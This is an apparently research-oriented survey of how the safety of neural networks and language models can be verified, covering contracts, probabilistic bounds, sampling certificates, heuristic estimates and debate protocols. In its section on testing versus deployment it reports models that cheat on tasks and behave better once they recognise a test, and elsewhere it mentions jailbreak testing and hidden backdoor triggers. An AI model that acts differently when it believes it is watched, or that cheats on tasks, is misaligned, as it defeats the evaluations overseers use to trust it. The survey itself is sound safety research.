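Assume-guarantee reasoning is the standard method for dividing a claim. Take a system with two components, M₁ and M₂, and a safety property P of the whole system. The proof has three steps:

1. Choose an assumption A about how M₂ behaves towards M₁.
2. Prove that M₁ guarantees P whenever it runs alongside a component that satisfies A.
3. Prove that M₂ satisfies A.

The combined system then satisfies P, although neither proof had to consider both components in detail.

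A contract pairs an assumption with a guarantee. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) defines one contract as refining another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. Developers who release new models every few months can replace a network with a new one that satisfies the old contract, and only step 3 needs a new proof.

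The main difficulty is choosing A. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018), an early proposal to use this method with neural networks, called it the main challenge. If A is too weak, step 2 fails, and if it is too strong, step 3 fails. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) compute the weakest assumption that makes step 2 work, using a finite-state model of M₁. M₂ satisfies this assumption exactly when the whole system is safe, so all the remaining difficulty is in step 3.

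### A plane that taxis by camera

Păsăreanu and colleagues tried this on an experimental Boeing system that keeps a plane near the centre line of a taxiway. TaxiNet, a 24-layer network, takes a camera image and estimates the plane's distance from the line and the angle between its heading and the line. A controller uses these estimates to steer the plane straight, left or right. The plane must stay within 8 metres of the line and within 35 degrees of its direction.

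Here M₁ is the controller together with the plane's motion, and M₂ is the camera together with the network. The researchers first confirmed that M₁ is safe if every estimate is correct. They then allowed the estimates to be arbitrarily wrong and computed which sequences of estimates still keep the plane safe. With three intervals for the distance, the resulting assumption had 7 states and took less than a tenth of a second to compute. With 101 intervals, it had 301 states and took 82 seconds. The network's size did not affect these results because the computation did not include the network.

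The same analysis shows which errors matter. Suppose the plane is far to the right of the line and pointing further right. With three intervals for the distance and three for the angle, the network can give nine different estimates. Three are acceptable, and all three make the controller turn left. Two of these three are wrong but harmless. This kind of contract is much weaker than requiring the network to be right about every picture.

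Even so, Păsăreanu and colleagues considered step 3 infeasible, because the network is complex and nobody can model the camera and the weather exactly. They instead turned the assumption into a monitor that halts the system when a sequence of estimates violates it. They used a model checker, a program that explores all states of a model, to confirm that the system with the monitor stays within both limits. But using error rates from 11,108 pictures, they also found that the probability of a halt approaches 1 as the plane keeps going, though more slowly with a more accurate network. Stopping is a reasonable response on a taxiway but wouldn't be in the air.

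A contract also doesn't indicate how dangerous the system is when the network breaks it. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) therefore replaced the contract for TaxiNet with measured error rates, one set for each lighting condition. TaxiNet judged the angle correctly in 91 percent of bright pictures but only 54 percent of dark ones. They computed how 20 time steps in each kind of light change the probabilities of the plane's possible positions, and chained these results together. For a plane with at least a 90 percent probability of starting correctly aligned, the worst-case probability of straying too far within 40 steps was 3 percent in bright light and 55 percent in the dark. Pooling all the pictures gave 31 percent, which is too high for bright light and too low for the dark.

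The guarantee weakens as more segments are chained. If each segment fails with probability at most ε and ends in a state where the same bound applies again, the rule that Watson and colleagues prove bounds the probability that a chain of k segments fails, in any order, by 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. For ε = 0.01 and 100 segments, that bound is 63 percent. Confidence in contracts that rest on tests also falls as they are combined. In *ScenicProver* (2025), the confidence levels of independent checks multiply, so twenty contracts that each hold with 95 percent confidence give only 36 percent for the whole set.

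### Safe decisions and unsafe flights

Today's tools can settle all the competition problems about the ACAS Xu networks, but each problem concerns a single decision, such as whether a network commands a turn when another aircraft approaches from straight ahead. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, asked instead whether the aircraft collide. Answering this requires tracking the commands of 45 networks and the movements of both aircraft, second by second.

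They worked backwards from all states in which the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other, which they divided into about 1.27 million groups. For each group, they computed which earlier states could have led there under the networks' commands. They rounded the networks' inputs to a grid to keep the number of cases finite, so they only had to run the networks on grid points. The method therefore works for a network of any size or design, provided it has few inputs.

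The search usually found a near-collision in less than a minute, and the same flight paths were unsafe without the rounding. In one of them, the aircraft was already leaving the intruder's path when the system steered it back in. The near-collisions occurred even though Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, instant compliance with every command and an intruder that flies in a straight line. Earlier proofs about single decisions did not reveal the problem because they didn't include the motion of the aircraft.

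Bak and Tran then restricted the speed of the aircraft under the system's control to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and proved the rounded system safe in this narrower range. The proof took about 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. Between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they again found near-collisions. Random simulation would probably not have located this boundary. In 150 million simulated flights at equal altitude, no near-collision occurred with the controlled aircraft flying faster than 452 feet per second, whereas the backward search found one at 882.

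Neither project carried out step 3 by analysing the network's weights, and proofs that do so are still rare. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) describes a way to derive the network's specification from the whole system's safety property, prove that the network meets it with a network verifier such as Marabou, and use the result in a proof assistant. It cites only one earlier attempt to verify such systems this way, by Teuber and colleagues.

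### Language models, one prompt at a time

The most drastic way to narrow the claim to be verified about a language model is to limit it to a single prompt. The model samples each token from probabilities it computes, so its possible answers to that prompt form a tree. The verifier must then determine how likely a harmful answer is.

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes guaranteed bounds on this probability. The tool keeps extending the most probable unfinished answer and passes each finished answer to a fixed checking program. Suppose finished harmless answers have a total probability of 0.60, finished harmful ones 0.15 and unfinished ones 0.25. The probability of a harmless answer must then be between 0.60 and 0.85. The bounds are valid whenever the tool stops.

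The table shows their results for 300 prompts on each of two tasks, completing code and continuing a text. Most of the prompts include instructions designed to provoke bad behaviour. A prompt counts as risky if the probability of an insecure or toxic answer is proven to exceed 10 percent, safe if that probability is proven to be 10 percent or less, and open if neither is proven.

| Model | Parameters | Code: risky / safe / open | Text: risky / safe / open |
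|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12 billion | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14 billion | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30 billion | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

The largest model left fewer prompts undecided than the smallest. The method only runs the model and never analyses its weights, so model size affects the compute needed for each run but not the number of possible answers. The size of the search depends on how long and varied the answers are. Wadhwa and colleagues limited answers to 32 tokens, at about two minutes per prompt, and they expect the search to grow very quickly as answers get longer. "Safe" is also a weak verdict, since it allows a bad answer one time in ten.

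Proving that a prompt is risky is often easier than proving that it is safe. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) steer a search towards harmful answers and add up the probabilities of those they find. The sum can't exceed the true probability of harm, even if the steering works badly. But a low sum doesn't prove that the prompt is safe, because the search may have missed harmful answers.

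Proofs for single prompts can cover a whole set of prompts if the set is small. Wadhwa and colleagues built their prompt sets by combining up to 50 requests per task with 100 to 200 hostile contexts each. They checked a random sample of 300 prompts from the privacy set and concluded, with 95 percent confidence, that at least 42 percent of the prompts in that set are risky for every model, meaning that the model reveals a real email address more than 10 percent of the time. The sample took under 25 minutes to verify. The full set has at most about 10,000 prompts, so checking all of them would take about 14 hours and remove the need for a confidence level. The result would be a universal claim about a real language model, but it would cover only the prompts in the set, so an attacker could evade it by rewording one.

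Larger sets require sampling. In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) developed a programming language for describing sets of prompts, including pictures, and found with high confidence that the Qwen-VL model gives unsafe or incorrect driving advice at least 90 percent of the time for right turns in the rain. Such results apply to actual use only under strict conditions. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) lists the conditions for its own certificates: the weights, system prompt, method of choosing tokens and distribution of prompts must all stay the same.

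### Contracts inside a language model

A proof about all prompts would probably have to divide the model itself. In the taxiing system, the components were connected by two numbers with obvious meanings, a distance and an angle. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) warns that contracts are not enough if information loses its meaning as it passes between components. Between two layers of a language model, thousands of numbers pass for every token, and nobody knows what most of them mean. Dividing a model there looks more like splitting a graph into halves that share almost all their points than into halves that share three.

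*On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether trained classifiers divide naturally into one component per class. Each component had to be at least 30 percent smaller than the original network, and no two could overlap by more than half. Together, they had to agree with the original on at least 90 percent of the inputs it was least certain about. A small BERT model, a transformer for text, passed with about 5 percent disagreement when sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 classes. The same type of model failed with 21 percent disagreement when sorting news articles into four classes, and two image classifiers also failed. One method of removing weights cut the disagreement on the encyclopedia entries to 1 percent, but the resulting components overlapped by 99 percent.

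Lee and colleagues conclude that language transformers can be divided and vision models cannot. That seems premature, because division succeeded on only one of two language tasks. Their components also agree with the original only on most of a sample, which falls far short of a contract that a safety proof could use.

Interpretability research may yet produce better contracts. But even for tiny transformers, the compact proofs became much weaker when they bounded parts of the model separately, which is the same triangle problem. A usable contract must describe how the errors of different parts are related, and no one has written such contracts for a full language model. Developers could instead design narrow interfaces from the start, for example by letting one model pass only a choice from a short list to the next. The system would then lose any ability that depends on richer communication.

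### Harms that no single component causes

Some safety properties concern the system as a whole. A user could ask ten questions whose answers are individually harmless but together explain how to build a weapon. Contracts about individual answers can't exclude this. A contract can also restrict a sequence of outputs, as the one for the taxiing plane does with estimates, so a developer could limit what a user may learn over a whole conversation. That limit fails if the user spreads the questions over several accounts or several companies' models, because no component then has access to all ten.

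## What can be certified with high probability instead of certainty?

A developer can also make a weaker safety claim that allows rare failures, namely that the model misbehaves on at most a fraction p of inputs drawn from a stated distribution. Random testing can support such a claim.

### How many tests are enough?

If a model fails on a fraction p of inputs, it passes n independent random tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). For n = 3/p, this bound is about 5 percent. A developer whose model passes 3/p tests without a failure can therefore claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below p. This confidence describes the testing method, which a model with a higher failure rate would pass at most about one time in 20. Showing at this confidence that a model fails less than once in a thousand inputs takes about 3,000 tests, and showing that it fails less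 than once in a billion takes about 3 billion.

The number of tests does not depend on the size of the model. Each test takes longer to run on a larger model, but nobody has to analyse its weights. The coNP-hardness results don't apply because the developer no longer has to distinguish a model with no bad inputs from a model with one. Yao's theorem on non-zero error covers only tolerances below 2^−m for m input bits, where sampling would take more tests than there are inputs. Agarwal's statistical barrier applies to verifiers that must never certify a bad model, whereas a sampling test may do so 5 percent of the time.

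Sampling also works well with frequent releases, since a developer can run the same kind of test on every new model. But choosing one version from many candidates weakens the evidence. If 100 versions all have failure rates just above the limit p, at least one will almost certainly pass by luck. To keep 95 percent confidence in whichever version it releases, the developer has to divide the permitted 5 percent chance of error among the 100 versions. Each version then needs about 7.6/p tests instead of 3/p.

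The number of tests needed grows in proportion to 1/p. At one second per test, 3 billion tests take 95 years on one machine or three and a half days on 10,000 machines. For an agent whose tasks take an hour each, the same number of tests takes about 340,000 machine-years. The developer also has to recognise each failure. If an automated judge misses half of them, the developer needs twice as many tests with no detected failure.

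### Randomised smoothing

Random testing can't show that a classifier is robust around a particular photograph, because an attacker will look for the worst change instead of a random one. Randomised smoothing solves this by replacing the classifier f with a smoothed classifier g. To label a picture x, g adds random noise ε to it many times, runs f on the noisy copies and chooses the most common label:

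g(x) = the label c with the highest probability P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved a guarantee for g. If the most common label has probability at least p_A and every other label has probability at most p_B, then g gives the same label to every picture closer to x than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹(p) is the number that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) is about −1.28, so R ≈ 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

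Moving the picture moves its whole cloud of noisy copies. If the move is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap so much that the label probabilities can't change much, whatever f is. In the worst case, a flat boundary at right angles to the move separates the two labels. At a probability of 0.9, this boundary is 1.28 standard deviations from x, a distance of 0.64. Moving the picture that far puts it on the boundary, where both labels have probability ½.

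The proof uses only the two probabilities, so f can have any size or design. The developer has to estimate these probabilities by sampling, which limits the radius that can be certified. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the developer can conclude with 99.9 percent confidence that p_A is at least 0.99993. For σ = 0.5, this gives a radius of about 1.9. Ten times as many copies would raise it only to about 2.2.

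The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier g. The original classifier f may still change its label after a tiny alteration, so the developer has to deploy g, which requires running f many times for every picture. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the pictures harder to recognise.

In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues reduced this loss by using an existing image-generation model to remove the noise before classification. They certified 71 percent of ImageNet pictures for changes of total length up to 0.5, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. LipNeXt certified 41 percent for changes up to about 0.14, but its certificates are proofs and take a single run. Even a length of 0.5 is small, since in a 224 × 224 pixel picture it allows every colour value to change by about a third of a step. Words have no equivalent of slight noise, so versions for text delete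 or replace words at random, and their certificates cover a limited number of changed words.

### Statistical certificates for language models

For a single prompt, one can sample many answers and count the harmful ones. Nazeri and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard method for turning such a count into a range for the true rate. If none of n answers is harmful, the upper end of the range is 1 − (α/2)^(1/n), where 1 − α is the confidence. After 1,000 answers with none harmful, the upper end is 0.37 percent at 95 percent confidence. The simpler rule gives 0.3 percent because it assigns all of the permitted error to the upper limit instead of half.

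Such a certificate covers only the settings used in the test. One such setting is temperature, which controls how often a model picks less probable tokens. A user or developer can adjust it without changing the weights. In one example, Nazeri and colleagues found no harmful answers at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0.

Chaudhary and colleagues combined each of ten requests with 50 randomly chosen jailbreaks, texts meant to get around a model's safety training. For Qwen3-4B, they certified that at least 75 percent of answers were safe for six of the requests, and at most 21 percent for three others. For Llama-3.2-3B, the certified range for the share of safe answers averaged 39 to 90 percent. Ranges this wide can reveal a bad model, but they can't show that failures are rarer than one in a thousand.

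*C-SafeGen* (2026) certifies a language model together with the guardrails that filter its answers. The method computes an upper bound on the risk of unsafe output, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The method divides δ among the guardrail settings it tries, so the bound still holds for the setting it selects. The quality of the bound is limited by the sample of prompts used to compute it.

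A different kind of certificate covers every prompt, including hostile ones, but limits only the probability of particular answers. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) develops it for chatbots with a narrow purpose. A second model, trained only on permitted subjects, assigns each answer a probability without seeing the prompt. The system releases an answer only if the chatbot's probability of giving it is at most c times the probability the second model assigned it. If the second model gives a forbidden answer a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and c is 10⁵⁰, then no prompt can raise the chance of that answer above 10⁻⁵⁰ per attempt.

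This claim covers every prompt, and its proof is one line long however large the chatbot is. The design makes the proof easy, as it did with the extra unit that caps a network's output. But the limit applies to one exact wording at a time, and a dangerous idea may have far more than 10⁵⁰ wordings. In practice, the researchers check the limit on a finite collection of forbidden answers. The approach also depends on the chatbot having a narrow job, because a second model that covered everything a general assistant may discuss would also give many harmful answers a substantial probability.

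### Estimating failures that are too rare to sample

Some failures are so rare that no practical number of tests will produce one. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, is trying to estimate their probability from a model's weights instead.

The two-unit network, which computes |x₁ − x₂|, is a simple example of the advantage. Suppose the inputs are independent standard normal variables and an output above 8 counts as a failure. The difference x₁ − x₂ is then normal with variance 2, and a standard formula gives a failure rate of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. Random testing would need about 65 million inputs, on average, to find one failure.

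Eric Neyman's *Competing with sampling* (Alignment Research Center, 2025) gives a larger example. A catastrophe detector raises the alarm only if three conditions hold, each true of one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the alarm rate is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three rates separately takes roughly 3 million samples, whereas waiting for the alarm itself would take about 10¹⁸. The 10⁻¹⁸ estimate depends on independence. If the same inputs satisfy all three conditions, the alarm rate is one in a million, a trillion times higher.

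ARC's estimates start from such simple assumptions and correct them with a heuristic explanation, a formal description of the structure that makes the assumptions wrong. The explanation can be as long as the network and as incomprehensible to people. Neyman conjectures that every network has an explanation that makes the estimate at least as accurate as sampling with the same amount of computation. He calls this the matching sampling principle. He expects estimates for trained networks to be much better than sampling because these networks have more structure.

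The best results so far concern networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that tracks the averages, variances and higher-order correlations of the units' values from layer to layer, without running any inputs through the network. The paper proves that the method takes less computation than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width, provided the number of layers is fixed and the required accuracy is high enough. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the method also worked on ReLU networks. At a width of 256 units, it beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

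The advantage over sampling grows for rare events. With enough computation for 5,695 samples, sampling is less accurate than guessing zero once the true rate falls below about 1 in 5,700. Wu and colleagues' estimates had a typical error of less than 30 percent for rates 100 times lower than that.

None of this yet covers a trained language model. Wu and colleagues have good guarantees only for random weights, and they expect trained networks to require information about how training shaped the weights. In 2025, Neyman reported substantial progress, but not a full solution, for two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained. In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer says ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial case of turning a network's structure into a better estimate. He says continued failure to find one would be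 "a huge red flag".

### Short reasons where short proofs may not exist

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) bases its confidence that explanations exist on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. Neyman turned this principle into a precise conjecture in ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025).

The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which turn 3n input bits into 3n output bits and never give two inputs the same output. A circuit has property P if no input ending in n zeros leads to an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs ending in n zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random permutation, each of them has a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of leading to an output that also ends in n zeros, so the chance that none does is about e^(−2ⁿ). For n = 10, the expected number of violations is about 1,000, and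 the chance of none is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Yet a circuit that flips every bit has property P, because it turns the final n zeros into ones.

According to the conjecture, there is a polynomial-time checker that reads a circuit and a proposed reason and meets two conditions:

- For every circuit with property P, some reason of polynomial length makes the checker accept.
- For 99 percent of random circuits, no reason does.

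Property P, like the safety of a network, is a claim about every input, and deciding whether it holds is coNP-hard. For any logical formula F with n variables, we can build a circuit that reads three blocks x, y and z of n bits each. The circuit leaves z unchanged if F(x) is true and flips every bit of z if F(x) is false. An input with only zeros in z violates P exactly when F(x) is true, so the circuit has P exactly when F has no solution. If the checker had to reject every circuit without P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. But the checker may accept some of them, so circuits with P could all have short reasons that it accepts, even if some have no short proof of P.

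This weakening is a serious drawback for safety claims. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest at random. The number of independent chances to violate P falls from 2²ⁿ to 2ⁿ, so about 37 percent of such circuits have property P. The checker must accept all of those, and if nothing else distinguishes them from the other 63 percent, it will accept the others too. A developer could therefore receive a good reason for a model that still has bad inputs. The 99 percent figure also applies only to random circuits, so the conjecture does not protect against someone who designs a circuit to fool the checker.

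Critics also object that some coincidences happen by chance because so many are possible. Hilton, who works on the conjecture at ARC, replies that it takes 10 bits to single out one of about 1,000 possibilities, so if each has a 1 percent chance, about 10 coincidences are expected and only a much larger number needs explaining. Neyman suspects that the conjecture cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, but says ARC might change direction if someone disproved it.

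Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, proved that wide random neural networks have nearly independent outputs if their activation function is nonlinear and averages zero on normally distributed inputs. ReLU meets this condition only with a constant subtracted. Such networks could replace random circuits as the conjecture's standard for what counts as a coincidence.

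Outsiders may also be unable to check explanations. Winer accepts that if someone has deliberately scrambled a model's weights with cryptographic obfuscation, analysing the finished weights is hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore plans to record structure while training creates it. But Neyman does not require that anyone be able to check the resulting explanation, because some facts about a network are true only by an accident of training. A developer who watched the training could rely on such an explanation, but a regulator would have to trust the developer.

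### When tests differ from deployment

The 3/p rule assumes that test inputs come from the same distribution as deployment inputs. If no group of inputs is more than K times as common in deployment as in testing, the failure rate is at most K times as high, and K times as many tests make up for the difference. But an attacker who has found one bad prompt can send it every time. K is then 1 divided by that prompt's probability in testing, and for a long prompt this is far too large to make up for with more tests. Testing with known jailbreaks helps against those jailbreaks, but not necessarily against new ones.

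The rule also assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does in deployment. A model that recognises tests can break this assumption even if every test prompt looks like real use. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a short experiment on one task that invites cheating. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in 7 percent when the prompt began with a line explaining that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) likewise reports that suppressing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour.

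The effect doesn't always make models look safer. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but also telling it what the test was for improved or worsened the results substantially, depending on whether the stated purpose was right.

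Developers often don't know how much awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour. Anthropic found signs that this awareness had shaped a concrete choice in 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. Cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave little indication of how the model's behaviour changed as a result.

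If a model recognised a share q of its tests and behaved perfectly in all of those, n tests without a failure would support an upper limit of only 3/((1 − q)n) on its failure rate elsewhere. For q = 0.9, the developer would need ten times as many tests to support the same limit as if the model recognised none. If the model recognised every test, no number of tests would be enough.

More realistic tests reduce q. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulation of a coding agent at work inside an AI company, and models considered the possibility of being in a test much less often. A developer can also check a random sample of real conversations, which come from the right distribution and involve no test to recognise. But someone still has to notice the failures, and AISI warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let monitors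 catch misbehaving AI systems are weakening. Checking real conversations also finds failures only after they have happened, so it can't establish before release that a catastrophic failure is rare enough. An estimate computed from the weights could establish this without testing the model, but nobody can yet compute one for a frontier model.

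## Can interactive proofs certify what short written proofs cannot?

If NP ≠ coNP, some safe networks have no short written proof of safety. A verifier that can ask questions may still be able to confirm their safety. In an interactive proof, a verifier with little computing power exchanges messages with a powerful but untrusted prover, choosing its questions partly at random. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) gives the two standard requirements. If the claim is true, an honest prover convinces the verifier with high probability (completeness). If it is false, every prover fails to do so with high probability (soundness).

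Suppose a prover claims that no relabeling of the points would make two graphs identical. A verifier can test this claim without being told why the graphs differ. It secretly picks one of the graphs at random, shuffles its labels, shows the prover the result and asks which graph it came from. A sufficiently powerful prover can always answer correctly if the claim is true, but if it is false, the prover can only guess, and its chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

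In 1990, Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found a much more general method, the sum-check protocol. Adi Shamir extended it to prove that IP = PSPACE, which means that the problems with interactive proofs are exactly those that a computer can solve with polynomial memory. PSPACE contains coNP, because a computer can try every input in turn, reusing the same memory. So for every safe ReLU network, some prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier that the network is safe.

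### The sum-check protocol

The protocol proves how many solutions a logical formula has. If the formula describes bad inputs, a count of zero means the network is safe.

The formula "x₁ and x₂", for example, has one solution. As a polynomial it is g(x₁, x₂) = x₁ · x₂, which equals 1 if both variables are 1 and 0 for the other three assignments of 0 and 1. Calculations use the whole numbers from 0 to 100 and wrap around at 101. Because 101 is prime, these numbers form a field, in which the usual rules of algebra hold.

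1. The prover claims that the four values of g add up to 1. It sends the polynomial s₁(X) = g(X, 0) + g(X, 1), which is X.
2. The verifier checks that s₁(0) + s₁(1) = 1 and draws a random number, say 37. The prover now has to show that g(37, 0) + g(37, 1) equals s₁(37), which is 37.
3. The prover sends s₂(X) = g(37, X), which is 37X.
4. The verifier checks that s₂(0) + s₂(1) = 37 and draws another number, say 50. It calculates g(37, 50) itself. The result is 1,850, which wraps around to 32 and matches s₂(50).

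Now suppose a dishonest prover claims there are no solutions. Its first polynomial must satisfy s₁(0) + s₁(1) = 0, which rules out the true polynomial, X. It could send s₁(X) = 0. Two different polynomials of degree at most 1 agree at no more than one point, and these two agree at 0. If the verifier draws 0, the prover escapes detection, because the remaining claim is true.

If the verifier draws 37, the prover has to show that the sum g(37, 0) + g(37, 1) is 0, although it is actually 37. The prover must send a second false polynomial, which agrees with 37X at no more than one point. Unless the verifier draws that point, it will detect the false polynomial when it calculates g itself. The prover's false claim therefore goes undetected with a probability of at most 2/101, about 2 percent. Running the protocol five times reduces this to about three in a billion.

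With only four assignments, the verifier could have checked them all. But each additional variable doubles the number of assignments and adds only one round to the protocol. For a 3-SAT formula with 1,000 variables and 4,000 clauses, the verifier reads about four million numbers over 1,000 rounds. The prime has to be larger than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ so that a positive count can't equal zero modulo the prime. Each number then takes about 125 bytes, so the verifier reads about half a gigabyte in total. The chance that it is fooled is negligible.

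### The prover's work

The honest prover has a much harder job. Computing its first polynomial for this formula directly from the definition would require adding up 2⁹⁹⁹ terms. Some formulas have shortcuts, but all known honest provers for general coNP statements do exponential work.

There is also a general reason not to expect much better. If an honest prover could play its part in polynomial time with the help of reasonably short notes, such as a record of the network's training, it could send its program and notes to the verifier, which could then run both sides of the conversation alone. The program and notes would be a short written proof, except that checking it would involve random choices, which theorists generally expect to add little. So if a network has no short proof even of this kind, interaction can certify it only when the honest prover can do more than polynomial work, even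 with such notes.

Interaction is still useful when the prover's work is large but feasible. A small aircraft controller with five eight-bit inputs has about 1.1 trillion possible input combinations, and a developer with enough computers can test them all. A regulator may not be able to repeat the test, and a written record of it would have a trillion entries. Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum developed interactive proofs for this kind of situation that keep the prover's work polynomial in the size of the computation. The regulator's work would grow roughly in proportion to the size of the controller's network, and only slowly with the number of input combinations. No developer could do the prover's work this way for every possible prompt to a language model.

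### Questions that only people can answer

In the last step of the sum-check protocol, the verifier treats the formula as a polynomial and evaluates it at numbers such as 37 and 50, as well as 0 (false) and 1 (true). It can do this because it knows the formula. But if a safety claim depends on whether people would judge an answer harmful, there is no formula, and people can only judge actual answers, not the extra values the protocol needs. Complexity theorists model such judgements as an oracle, a black box that only answers queries. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that IP = PSPACE is false for computations that use a black box.

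A second prover can make up for this. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems debate a claim in front of a human judge. They proved that debate between provers with unlimited computing power can decide every problem in PSPACE, and this result holds with an oracle.

Real AI systems have limited computing power, so the 2023 paper restricts the honest debater to polynomial time. Debater A writes out a complete argument, debater B points to one step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the argument has a million steps, the honest debater does somewhat more work than writing them down, while the number of human judgements stays constant. The judge rejects B's objection if the step is correct, so B can't object arbitrarily.

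A further theorem allows for variation in human judgements. It assumes that a small change in the probabilities of human answers changes the probability of the final verdict by at most K times as much. The number of human answers needed then grows with K², and the honest side wins with a probability of at least 3/5, which repetition can increase. In the published protocol, even K = 1 would require about 20 million answers to a single question, though this number can probably be lowered considerably. Brown-Cohen and colleagues formalised the theorem in Lean but ran no experiments, so the evidence is theoretical.

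The theorems assume that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately and that a person could check the whole argument, given enough time. The protocol reduces how much of the argument people have to read, but A still has to write it. The protocol therefore can't certify a safe network that has no short proof either.

A claim about all inputs also allows a much simpler debate. Debater A claims that a network is safe, and debater B wins by naming a bad input, which the judge checks by running the network once. B would find any bad input if it had unlimited computing power, but when its computing power is limited, its failure to find one proves no more than any other failed attack. If someone has planted a cryptographic backdoor, a computationally limited B can't find the trigger even if it knows that the backdoor is there.

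### When both debaters know there is a flaw

Something similar can happen in debates that split a claim into smaller ones. Suppose x is the product of two huge primes, and A falsely claims that x is prime. A divides the numbers between 1 and x into ten intervals and claims that none contains a factor. A quick test shows both debaters that x isn't prime, so at least one of these claims must be false. But B can't say which, because that would require finding a factor. Beth Barnes called this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose without prompting in early debate experiments.

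*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) instead has B estimate how likely each part of A's argument is to be true. A then has to say which estimate is wrong and in which direction. In the example, B can assign each interval a 10 percent chance of containing a factor. A can only guess where the factor is, so it can't gain much by disputing these numbers. The paper proves that B, using not too much more computation than A, can always find estimates that A can't distinguish from the truth on average.

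This makes it harder to defend true claims, because B can assign low probabilities to many parts of a correct argument. The protocol therefore needs an honest A that can answer every subclaim, and an argument that isn't too sensitive to errors in the subclaims. An argument is ρ-stable if errors with probability at most ε in each part change the conclusion with probability at most ρ · ε. For example, the claim that most studies support a drug has ρ = 4 if two thirds of the studies support it, however many studies there are. Under these assumptions, A's best strategy gives correct answers with probability close to 1. A July 2026 revision corrected the definition of stability, because an error in the original version had invalidated the main theorem. The results are again purely theoretical.

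Universal safety claims fit these conditions badly. If A divides "every input is safe" into two halves, an error in either can change the conclusion, so ρ is 2. The reward that the protocol guarantees an honest A then halves with each level of division. Covering a billion inputs takes 30 levels, which reduces the reward to about 1/2³¹. B's estimates must be accurate enough for such a small reward to matter, and B's work grows with the inverse square of the permitted error. B would need at least 2⁶² steps, while checking the inputs one by one would take about 2³⁰ runs.

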